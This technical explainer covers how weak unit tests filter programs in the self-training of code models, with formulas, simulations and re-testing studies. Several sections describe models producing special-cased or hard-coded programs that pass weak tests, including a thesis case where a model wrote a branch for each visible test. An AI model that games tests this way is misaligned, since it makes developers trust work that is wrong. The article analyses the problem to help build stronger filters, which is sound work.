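# Weak unit tests as filters in the self-training of code models

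## How code models are trained on their own tested programs

Code models are language models that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers can improve them by training them on good solutions to programming problems, but these are slow and somewhat expensive for people to write. Self-training avoids much of that time and expense by having the model write many candidate programs for each problem. The developers then run the programs and train the model on the ones that work.

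Unit tests are used to select which of the model's programs it trains on. A unit test calls a program with one input and compares the result with the expected output. A program that passes every test in the suite counts as an accepted program and can enter the training data. It may still be wrong, because three tests check only three inputs, while most functions have to handle far more, and a program with faulty logic can still get those three right. The model trains on an incorrect accepted program exactly as it trains on a correct one.

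### One round of self-training

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied this recipe to PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, and called their version ReST-EM. One round on programming problems went as follows.

1. The researchers took 2,342 training problems from the introductory level of APPS, a collection of exercises from programming websites.
2. For each problem the model wrote 64 programs. It sampled with some randomness, so the 64 differed from one another.
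3. A computer ran every program on the tests for its problem. The verdict was a single bit: 1 for a program that passed all of them, 0 for any other.
4. The researchers threw away the programs with a 0 and kept at most ten of the rest per problem. Without that cap, easy problems, for which many samples pass, would have filled the training set.
5. They fine-tuned the model on the kept programs, which means that they adjusted its parameters to make each kept program more probable as an answer to its problem.
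6. The fine-tuned model wrote the programs for the next round.

Steps 1 to 5, done once, are rejection sampling. Repeating them in rounds, each time with samples from the newly trained model, is expert iteration. ReST-EM has one peculiarity: every round fine-tunes the original model afresh, so only the data improves from round to round. Singh and colleagues found that this did about as well on APPS as continuing from the last model, and clearly better on a second set of problems. (On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round.)

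Fine-tuning maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is the problem, y is the program, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the program, and r(x, y) is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Programs that fail therefore contribute nothing. Because correctness affects the formula only through r, a wrong program that passes the tests is treated the same as a correct one.

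Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) still used this recipe in *GiFT*, running three rounds of it on two open models of about seven billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. They changed how the model samples programs but kept the test filter. In their standard version, the model wrote 60 programs per problem and they kept eight. When a problem had fewer than eight accepted programs, they repeated the ones it had until there were eight. If a hard problem yields one accepted program and that program is wrong, the training set then contains eight copies of the error.

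Developers also use the method on agents, models that edit a whole software repository over many steps. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempted each task ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts whose final change to the code passed the tests. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from about 11% to about 20%. Its main problem at the start had been badly formatted commands, so part of the gain probably came from better formatting. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling a standard method for training agents, and *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a three-round version of it.

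Reinforcement learning uses the same pass or fail verdict as a reward. It makes programs that passed more probable and programs that failed less probable, and it draws new samples from the updated model at every step. *Is it RL or Data?* examines GRPO, which compares each program's reward with the rewards of other samples for the same problem. If all the samples in a group pass or all fail, the group has no effect on the model, whereas rejection sampling can still train on every program in a group that all passed.

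### Where the tests come from

People wrote the tests for two of the best-known problem sets. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, paid crowd workers to write MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks, each with a problem statement, a reference solution and three tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 problems of HumanEval by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. HumanEval is normally used to evaluate models after training, not to filter the programs they train on.

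APPS takes its tests from programming sites such as Codeforces and Kattis. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems with 131,777 tests and split the problems evenly into a training half and a test half. The figure that people usually quote, 21.2 tests per problem, belongs to the test half. That half accounts for roughly 106,000 tests, which leaves about 26,000 for the 5,000 training problems, or around five each. Self-training draws on the training half, so its filter is much thinner than the headline number suggests. (The average for the introductory problems alone may differ.)

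| Problem set | Problems | Origin of the tests | Tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | Crowd workers | 3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | Written by the researchers | 7.7 on average |
| APPS, test half | 5,000 | Programming sites | 21.2 on average, some with only 2 |
| APPS, training half | 5,000 | Programming sites | About 5 on average (from the totals) |

For repository tasks, the tests usually come from a pull request, which is a developer's proposed change to a project, submitted with tests for it. *Polar* (2026) uses a typical filter, which accepts a model's attempt only if the tests that failed before the developer's change now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. It accepted 504 of 1,638 attempts. The acceptance rate was above 50% in one repository with many bug fixes and below 20% in data-processing projects with longer test suites. *Polar* attributes the difference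 to task difficulty, but longer suites may also catch more wrong changes, and acceptance rates alone cannot separate the two effects.

A model can also write the tests for its own programs, as in SelfCodeAlign, which Li and colleagues cite. This removes the need for human-written tests, but a model that has misread a problem may make the same mistake in both the program and the test. *ACE* (2026) has a model generate only test inputs, chosen to make candidate programs fail when they run, so the model doesn't need to supply expected outputs.

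It also matters whether the model can read the tests. Visible tests are included in the prompt, and hidden tests are used only for grading. Austin and colleagues put all three MBPP tests in the prompt, so none were hidden. This did little harm in their setting. Their largest model solved 55.2% of the problems with one test in the prompt and 58.4% with three, which suggests that it mostly did not tailor its programs to the tests.

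In *Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023), a master's thesis on a smaller model, the model could see all three tests during self-training and began to write an "if" statement for each one. To prevent this, van der Vleuten showed the model only one test and graded its programs on all three. In APPS, hidden tests can leak through the problem statements, which often include worked examples. These examples matched the hidden tests exactly in 89 of 1,951 training problems, and van der Vleuten found many more that differed only in formatting.

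### Four programs that pass the same three tests

One MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Its three tests are:

```python
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

All four of the following programs, written for illustration, pass.

```python
# Correct
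def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    i, j = s.find(ch), s.rfind(ch)
    if i == -1:
        return s
    return s[:i] + s[i+1:j] + s[j+1:]

# Partial: deletes every occurrence
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")

# Special-cased: a branch for one test, a crude rule for the rest
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    if s == "hello":
        return "heo"
    return s[1:-1]

# Hard-coded: looks up stored answers
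def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return {"hello": "heo", "abcda": "bcd", "PHP": "H"}.get(s)
```

A partial solution is a real attempt at the general problem that fails on some inputs. A special-cased solution has branches for particular test inputs, beside general logic or in place of it. A hard-coded solution returns stored outputs and computes nothing. One more input, which Austin and colleagues wrote as a challenge test, tells all four apart:

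| Program | Three original tests | Result for `remove_Occ("hellolloll", "l")` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | `"helollol"` (right) |
| Partial | Pass | `"heoo"` |
| Special-cased | Pass | `"ellollol"` |
| Hard-coded | Pass | `None` |

The hard-coded program is easier to catch than the partial one, because almost any fourth test exposes it. The partial program fails only when the character occurs three or more times, so a tester could add dozens of ordinary words without noticing the fault.

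A model really did write the partial program. When Austin and colleagues inspected their best model's solutions, every one passed the three tests and every one deleted all occurrences, so all the programs accepted as training data for this problem would have been wrong. Austin and colleagues also saw hard-coding, but only very occasionally. One task was to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on), and the only true case in its tests was 383. The model's program returned True for 383 and False for everything else.

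### Counting the errors of a test suite

A suite can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that they reject. Hendrycks and colleagues give a real count of false positives. They took the APPS problems with only two tests, found the 12 that the model GPT-Neo 2.7B had passed, and checked those 12 solutions by hand. Eight were wrong. With 890 such problems in all, the counts are:

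| | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 4 | 8 (false positives) |
| Tests reject | 0 (false negatives, assumed) | 878 |

The table gives two rates. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is 8 of 886, or 0.9% (right-hand column). The wrong share is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 8 of 12, or 67% (top row). For problems with three tests, the same check found one wrong program among six accepted, a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% and a wrong share of 17%. These samples are tiny and come from a weak 2021 model, so they are little evidence of what a current model would produce.

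The zero in the table is an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that sites with many users would have found and fixed any test that rejects correct programs. But when van der Vleuten ran the first reference solution for each problem in the training half of APPS, only 93.28% passed the hidden tests. Either some tests reject correct programs, or some reference solutions are wrong or do not run properly in the test software. False negatives deprive a self-training run of some good examples, but they do not affect the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

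Hendrycks and colleagues call the 0.9% a "false positive rate" and conclude that the noise in their benchmark is small. That conclusion is fair for a benchmark, since eight misjudged problems out of 890 change a score by less than one percentage point. But someone who used the same two tests to choose training data would discard the 878 rejected programs and train on the other 12, eight of which are wrong. The share of wrong programs is this high because GPT-Neo solved only four of the 890 problems correctly.

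## How test strength sets the share of wrong programs kept

The two-test suites in APPS rejected about 99% of GPT-Neo's wrong programs, and most of the programs that passed were wrong all the same. Three quantities determine how often this happens:

- π is the share of the model's samples that are correct.
- α is the chance that a correct program passes the tests.
- β is the chance that a wrong program passes them, which is the false-acceptance rate.

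Take 1,000 samples for a problem with π = 0.30, α = 0.95 and β = 0.10. Of the 300 correct programs, 285 pass. Of the 700 wrong ones, 70 pass. The developers keep 355 programs, and 70 of those, about 20%, are wrong. In general:

wrong share = (1 − π)β / (πα + (1 − π)β)

The numerator counts the wrong programs that pass, and the denominator counts all programs that pass. The ratio of wrong to correct programs in the kept set is often easier to think about, and it equals (1 − π)/π multiplied by β/α. The model's skill at the problem sets the first factor, and the tests affect only the second. Drawing more samples for the same problem does not change the ratio, because both counts grow in proportion.

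False negatives slightly raise the share of wrong programs kept, because they remove correct ones. Halving α raises that share as much as doubling β does, but in practice α usually varies less than β. If α falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in the example, the wrong share rises only from 20% to 23%. β was about 0.1% for GPT-Neo on the APPS problems with three tests, and can be 25% elsewhere.

### Why hard problems fill the kept set with errors

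With α fixed at 0.95, the formula gives these wrong shares:

| Share of samples that are correct (π) | Wrong share at β = 0.10 | Wrong share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 34% |

In the bottom right cell, the tests reject 99 of every 100 wrong programs, but a third of the kept programs are still wrong. To hold the wrong share at 5%, a suite can have a β of about 2% when π is 0.30, but on the harder problem, where π is 0.02, it needs a β of about 0.1%, which is some twenty times stricter. If a developer uses equally strong tests everywhere, the kept programs will therefore be mostly correct for problems the model can already solve and mostly wrong for those it cannot.

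Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, supply realistic values for these quantities. They used HumanEval's original tests as the filter and counted a program as correct if it also passed HumanEval+, an augmented suite for the same problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, they put α at 1 and β at 0.25. They called a task easy if at least half of the model's samples were correct. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total, with 87% of samples correct, and on the hard tasks 13% were correct. Put into the formula, these values give a wrong share of about 4% on the easy tasks and 63% on the hard ones. With one sample per task, the hard tasks would supply about 22% of the accepted programs and 83% of the wrong ones. (A lower π is also one reason to expect more false positives from weaker models, which Stroebl and colleagues did find.)

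They use a single β for both groups, which is a simplification. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same two terms but lets α and β differ from task to task, which is more realistic because one problem may have a thorough test suite and the next a weak one. The formula holds for each problem separately, and a figure pooled across problems can hide a few where nearly every program kept is wrong.

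Suppose, with the same parameters, that developers keep sampling a task until a program passes. If the first program passes, the chance that it is wrong is 16%. The chance is 42% if the first fails and the second passes, and 58% if the first two fail and the third passes. It rises even though the tests stay the same, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with an option to give the model further attempts at hard problems and show it how its earlier program failed. That feedback may raise π on the later attempts, so these figures may not apply to that pipeline.

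*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the effect of difficulty. The researchers took model-written programs that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems. Part of the difference could come from weaker tests on the hard problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of π.

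### More tests and stronger tests

The obvious way to lower β is to add tests, but how much this helps depends on what the wrong programs get wrong. Suppose that 80% of the wrong programs for a problem have an obvious fault, which a random test exposes half the time. The other 20% fail only in a corner case, which a random test hits one time in a hundred. The `remove_Occ` program that deletes every occurrence has a fault of this sort. If the random tests are independent, then after n of them

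β = 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ

The next comparison is between suites of random tests and a suite of three random tests plus one written for the corner case. The corner-case test always catches the corner-case fault and, like any other test, catches the obvious faults half the time.

| Suite | β | Wrong share at π = 0.30 | Wrong share at π = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random tests | 0.29 | 42% | 94% |
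| 10 random tests | 0.18 | 31% | 90% |
| 100 random tests | 0.07 | 15% | 79% |
| 3 random tests and 1 aimed test | 0.05 | 11% | 72% |

The first few random tests remove many of the programs with obvious faults. After ten tests, more than 99% of the wrong programs that still pass have the corner-case fault, and each further random test removes only about 1% of them. It would take about 138 random tests to match the suite of four.

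Ma and colleagues measured something similar on real errors. They collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong submissions by human users for each. Their baseline generated random inputs and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. Their method, SAGA, gave a language model ten correct solutions per problem and pairs, each with a user's failed submission and the same user's corrected version. The model then wrote scripts to generate inputs on which such programs would give different outputs. On the problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests rejected 82.85% of the wrong submissions, and 50 SAGA tests rejected 93.81%. β was therefore about 17% with the random tests and about 6% with half as many SAGA tests.

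They also counted the problems for which a suite rejected every known wrong submission. The random suites did this for 22% of problems and the SAGA suites for 41%, so even the targeted tests usually missed at least one wrong submission. Both sets of figures are for human errors. Ma and colleagues found that language models' errors cluster more than human errors do, so the β for a model's own programs could be quite different.

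Ma and colleagues argue that random tests level off because their results are correlated, so a program that passes one is more likely to pass the next. Let p be the average chance that a test exposes the error and ρ the average correlation between tests. Then n tests are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, any number of tests is equivalent to at most five independent ones, and detection stops near 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The formula comes from survey sampling, and Ma and colleagues offer the ceiling only as an approximation. In the example with two faults, there is no strict ceiling, only a very slow decline. A true ceiling arises when the generator never produces the necessary input, such as one large enough to make a slow program time out.

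The number of tests is also a poor predictor of how many faults a suite catches when the suites cover different pieces of code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for methods in large Java projects. They planted small faults in the code and computed each suite's mutation score, the share of faulty versions it catches. The correlation between the number of tests and this score was very weak, between about −0.11 and 0.10 when they pooled all the models. Inozemtseva and Holmes had earlier found a strong positive correlation for human-written tests.

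The two results can be reconciled because the studies varied suite size in different ways. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew suites of set sizes from one pool of tests, so a larger suite just had more tests of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues let the models choose how many tests to write, and a model may write more for a method because the method is complicated. Adding a test to an existing suite can never raise β, since a program must still pass all the earlier tests as well as the new one. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) likewise reports that models became better at telling good solutions from bad ones when they wrote more than ten tests per problem.

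An extra test can do harm through α, however, if its expected output is wrong. Human-written tests are occasionally wrong, and model-written ones more often. Suppose each model-written test has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A correct program then passes one test 95% of the time, but passes all ten of a set of ten only 60% of the time. Gureja and colleagues saw signs of this when they raised the number of model-written tests from one to four. The stricter filters removed hard problems disproportionately, which the researchers attributed partly to weaknesses in the generated tests. Losing hard problems may well lower the overall share of wrong programs, since errors are concentrated in those problems, but it also makes the training set easier.

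One remedy is to keep programs that pass most of the tests, say at least seven of ten. In the example, this would raise α from 60% to 99.9%. It would also raise the chance of accepting a program with an obvious fault from 0.1% to 17%, and the tests would catch almost no corner-case faults. Lowering the threshold therefore makes sense only if the tests are unreliable and the wrong programs tend to fail many of them.

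Tests aimed at corner cases avoid most of this trade-off, if someone can find those cases. Gureja and colleagues automate the search by showing a model several candidate solutions to a problem and asking for tests that at least one of them fails. This targets the errors in the sample, but comparing candidates doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, as happened with `remove_Occ`.

### Line coverage and the power to reject

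Developers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run when the tests run. Coverage is easy to measure and does not require a collection of wrong programs, but a line counts as covered if it runs, even if no test checks what it did.

Coverage can make the same tests look more thorough for a wrong program than for a correct one, as it does for `remove_Occ`. The wrong program, a partial solution, has a single line in its body, so any one of the three tests gives it 100% coverage. The correct program has four lines, one of which handles a character that does not occur in the string. None of the three tests includes that case, so the correct program gets 75%.

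*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) measured the coverage of tests separately from their power to reject wrong programs. In this benchmark, a model has to rebuild a whole piece of software, such as a compression tool or a database, from the finished program and its documentation. An agent wrote the tests, a median of 770 per task, by running the original program and recording its behaviour. These tests ran 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

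To see whether the tests checked anything, Yang and colleagues ran them on a trivially incorrect dummy program. Without quality control on the tests, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. Some tests were weak but still added to coverage. One ran the program's help command and checked only that the program exited without an error, another accepted either of two outputs when only one was right, and a third caught its own failures and ignored them.

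Yang and colleagues then added an automatic check for such patterns and had the agent rewrite the tests it flagged. This cut the dummy's pass rate to 3.7%, and they threw out the tests the dummy still passed. Four strong models also had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the new tests than on tests written without the check. Wrong expected outputs are unlikely to explain this drop, since the original program had to pass every test.

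The dummy's pass rate is the share of tests in a suite that the dummy passes. At 18.5%, about 140 of 770 tests would accept any program that runs. This rate is different from β, the share of wrong programs that pass the whole suite. A dummy that passes 18.5% of the tests still fails the suite. A low pass rate is only a minimum requirement, because a test that rejects the dummy may well accept a partial solution, which does far more than the dummy.

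Studies suggest that coverage is of limited use for judging test suites. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that coverage is a poor indicator of a suite's effectiveness once the number of tests is held constant. Zhao and colleagues found that coverage does help to compare models, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between average coverage and average mutation score across models. Among suites from a single model, however, most correlations were below 0.2. Coverage was no longer a reliable guide to whether tests would find a bug when the code the model read before writing them might already contain it. This happens in self-training whenever a model reads its own candidate program before writing tests.

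The mutation score comes closer to measuring a training filter's strength, because it counts rejected programs. But the faults are artificial, and a suite that catches a flipped comparison sign may miss an error that comes from misreading the problem statement. The most direct approach is to run the suite on the model's own wrong programs. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this to build filters that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of a set of the model's incorrect samples, so their β values are about 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The method requires a stronger set of tests to establish which samples are incorrect, and a developer who has one could use it as the filter instead.

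### What happens over repeated rounds

To show how expert iteration affects different kinds of program, we can divide the samples into classes, multiply each class's share by its pass rate, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. As a simplification, we assume that the next model produces the classes in exactly these proportions.

Suppose that 20% of the model's programs are correct at the start, 5% are special-cased and 75% are wrong in other ways. The correct and special-cased programs always pass the tests, and the others pass one time in ten.

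| | Correct | Special-cased | Other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First samples | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Kept in round 1 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Kept in round 2 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Kept in round 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.3% |

The correct share quadruples, and the total wrong share of the kept programs falls from 38% to 20%. But the special-cased share also quadruples, from 5% to 20%, so there is still one special-cased program for every four correct ones. The filter cannot change that ratio because it treats the two classes identically. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 32.5% in the first samples to 79% and then 97% in the next two models, with no sign that a fifth of the programs were special-cased.

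The results are worse if correct programs sometimes fail the tests. If their pass rate is 0.8 and everything else stays the same, the number of special-cased programs per correct one grows by a quarter every round, from 0.25 to 0.31, 0.39 and 0.49. The correct share of the kept programs peaks at 69% in round 2 and then declines, and from round 7 the special-cased programs outnumber the correct ones. In the long run, the class with the highest pass rate makes up nearly all of the kept programs, no matter how rare it was at first.

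A program that special-cases the test inputs could pass more tests than a correct program if some tests have wrong expected outputs and the model can see them. The correct program fails those tests, while one that returns the stored answers passes. This is much harder with hidden tests, because the model would have to guess which inputs to treat specially.

The idealization leaves out several things, which don't all change the result in the same direction. It assumes that "other wrong" programs have a fresh chance of failing the tests in each round. Real runs often reuse the same problems and tests, so a partial solution that passed in round 1 will pass again if the model reproduces it. If the model only reproduced its kept programs, all of them would pass in round 2 and the wrong share would stay at 38%. The table is therefore optimistic about how quickly ordinary errors disappear.

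It also assumes that the proportions of the classes are fixed and that the model carries nothing it learns from one problem to another. A model that trains on special-cased programs for some problems might start to special-case on others, and the share of special-cased programs would then grow faster than it would through selection alone. Or the model might learn methods from correct programs that carry over to new problems, while stored answers do not, and the ratio of correct to special-cased programs would improve. Only training experiments can show which happens.

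Capping the number of programs kept per problem gives more weight to hard problems, where the filter works worst. Singh and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem and kept at most ten. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.10, about 23 of 64 samples pass for a problem with π = 0.30, and seven or eight pass for one with π = 0.02. Of all these passing programs, 36% are wrong. A cap of ten discards more than half of the easier problem's programs but rarely affects the harder one's, which raises the wrong share to about 47%.

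Finally, ReST-EM restarts from the original model in every round, which limits how far the drift can go. Fine-tuning also does not make a model reproduce its training set exactly. If each round moves the original model only halfway towards the kept programs, and correct programs pass at a rate of 0.8, the special-cased share of the kept set levels off at about 42%, whereas without restarts it would approach 100%.

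## Short programs re-tested with larger suites

Researchers can find out how many of the programs a test suite accepted are wrong only by checking them again with a stricter method. They have read the accepted programs, run them on a suite with added tests, or submitted them to the contest site the problem came from. This is practical for short programs such as single functions and contest solutions, which run quickly and have clear specifications.

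### Accepted contest programs checked by hand

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) published early estimates for several datasets in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They fine-tuned and evaluated AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, on CodeContests, a dataset they assembled largely from the contest site Codeforces. The site truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the researchers could copy mostly small ones.

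The researchers made more tests by altering existing inputs. A script flipped bits, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. The process stopped at 200 new tests per problem or ten hours of processor time. They also removed problems from the validation and test parts of the dataset that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass the latter.

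To estimate the share of accepted programs that were wrong, they used a model with one billion parameters. For each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems the model had solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs with wrong outputs | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
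| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after adding tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates. They are wrong shares, because the researchers looked only at accepted programs.

The fall from 62% to 4% is large, even for such small samples. With two wrong programs among 50, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Subtracting one column from the other gives the share of slow positives, which are programs that give correct outputs but are too inefficient for the stated limits. They made up 26% of accepted programs with the original tests and 42% with the added ones. Their share grew because the new tests removed many programs with wrong outputs but left the slow ones, probably because altering a small input produces another small input.

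The model drew up to a million samples per problem on CodeContests, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. With that many attempts, it passes the tests on some problems for which it almost never writes a correct program, and the formula in the previous section gives a high wrong share for such problems. A self-training run with 64 samples per problem would pass the tests on fewer of them. On the other hand, the 4% comes from the validation part of CodeContests, where each problem had about 203 hidden and generated tests. The training part, which a self-training run would use, had about 94 per problem, and the researchers did not remove its weakly tested problems.

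### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

Checking by hand is slow. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Their tool, EvalPlus, extends a problem's test suite as follows.

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
2. A script alters these inputs according to their type. It adds or subtracts one from a number, removes or repeats an item in a list, or changes part of a string. This yields about 1,000 more inputs.
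3. The tool discards inputs that the function is not supposed to handle. For 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the researchers wrote explicit conditions for this, such as that a number must be positive.
4. The tool runs the reference solution and the candidate program on every input, and rejects the candidate if their outputs differ.

The augmented suite, HumanEval+, has 764.1 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 in the original by the researchers' count. (Four problems with over 100 random checks each inflate the 9.6. Without those checks the average is 7.3.)

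Liu and colleagues re-tested programs from 26 models on HumanEval+, and almost every score fell. If we treat the HumanEval+ results as correct, the drop divided by the original score is the share of originally accepted programs that are wrong. The last column of this table gives that share for seven of the models, each of which wrote one program per problem.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong share of accepted programs |
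|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 5% |

Most of these are well below AlphaCode's estimate of 30% for the same original tests. Each model here had one attempt and gave its most probable program, so it mostly passed on problems that were easy for it, whereas AlphaCode's model had 200 attempts at each problem. The percentages for the weakest models are also based on very few programs. Vicuna's 5%, for example, is one program out of 19.

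A small share of the 764 tests caught most of the wrong programs that the full suite caught. HumanEval+ rejected 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests. Liu and colleagues then built much smaller suites by adding a few tests to the original ones. Adding tests to preserve code coverage gave a suite of 11.3 tests per problem, which rejected only four of the 20 programs. Adding tests that caught small faults planted in the reference solution gave 11.4 tests per problem and rejected nine. Adding tests that had caught other models' wrong programs gave 13.8 tests per problem and rejected 16. These results agree with the evidence in the previous section that coverage is a poor guide to a suite's strength, and they suggest that one model's errors are a useful guide to another's.

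The re-testing also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Of the 164 original reference solutions, 18 were faulty: ten had bad logic, five failed on edge cases and three were too slow. One, a date validator, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them. Otherwise the added tests would have rejected correct programs whose output differed from that of a faulty solution.

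### Verdicts from official tests and contest sites

An augmented suite may still miss errors and so underestimate the share of programs that are wrong. Contest problems allow a better check, because the organisers have their own tests, written to catch both wrong and slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the organisers' verdicts to measure the quality of several test suites, including its own.

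Their method, HardTestGen, has the model GPT-4o produce inputs in several ways:

- GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly.
- It writes a program that generates random inputs within the limits of the problem, and the researchers run this 20 times. If the answer falls into a few categories, such as "Yes" and "No", it writes one generator for each category instead, so that the tests cover them all.
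- It describes flawed solutions that a programmer might try, works out when they would fail or run too slowly, and writes generators for those situations.

GPT-4o also writes a function that discards invalid inputs. To get the expected outputs, the researchers run up to eight human-written solutions. They require two of these to agree on more than 90% of the inputs and keep only the inputs on which the two agree. This produces about 39 tests per problem for 26,600 problems, at a cost of about 23 cents per problem.

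The inputs aimed at flawed solutions matter most for slow programs. In one AtCoder problem, the task is to find the longest possible walk to the right across a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights, starting from any square and continuing as long as the next square is no higher. One model's program simulated the walk from every square, which is far too slow in the worst case. But on random heights a walk usually ends after a step or two, so the program finished in time and passed. It timed out only on a long sequence of descending heights, which one of GPT-4o's generators produced.

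For the comparison, He and colleagues took 653 problems from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. They had three models write ten programs for each problem. They ran the AtCoder programs on official tests that AtCoder had once made public, and submitted a sample of the Codeforces programs to Codeforces. Slow programs counted as wrong, and made up 30% of the models' wrong programs. The other suites compared were from CodeContests and TACO, a contest dataset for which a language model wrote test inputs directly.

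Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, so it is 100% minus the wrong share. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, which is α in the formula. Difficulty runs from level 1, for beginners, to level 4 and above. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Tests | Precision, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
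| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | TACO | 96.4 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 17.8 | 79.0 |
| | CodeContests | 92.6 | 63.9 | 39.3 | 10.8 | 86.0 |
| | HardTestGen | 95.2 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.9 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | TACO | 92.8 | 86.8 | 67.0 | 34.1 | 78.9 |
| | CodeContests | 90.0 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 24.1 | 89.6 |
| | HardTestGen | 93.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 59.7 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| | CodeContests | 99.5 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 57.7 | 89.0 |
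| | HardTestGen | 99.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 96.5 |

Precision falls with difficulty in every row. On the easiest problems, the choice of suite hardly matters. On the hardest, 82% of the 7B model's programs that pass the TACO tests are wrong, compared with 44% of those that pass the HardTestGen tests. Both suites judged the same programs, so the share of correct samples, π, cancels out in the comparison. The figures imply that the HardTestGen tests had a false-acceptance rate between a fifth and a sixth of TACO's. Even with the HardTestGen tests, a developer who trained on the accepted programs for the hardest problems would have about four wrong programs for every five correct ones.

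The same calculation for GPT-4o's programs on the hardest problems gives a false-acceptance rate about half TACO's, so the stronger tests helped less. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write correct but inefficient solutions, which the larger HardTestGen inputs catch. Only 14.9% of the wrong human submissions had exceeded the time limit.

They also tested parts of their suite separately. Precision for the 7B model on the hardest problems was 8% with only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Adding the random generators raised it to 48%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 56%. At level 2, most of the improvement came from the aimed inputs, which raised precision from 53% to 95%. The suite with only the small inputs is much like what a developer gets by asking a model for tests.

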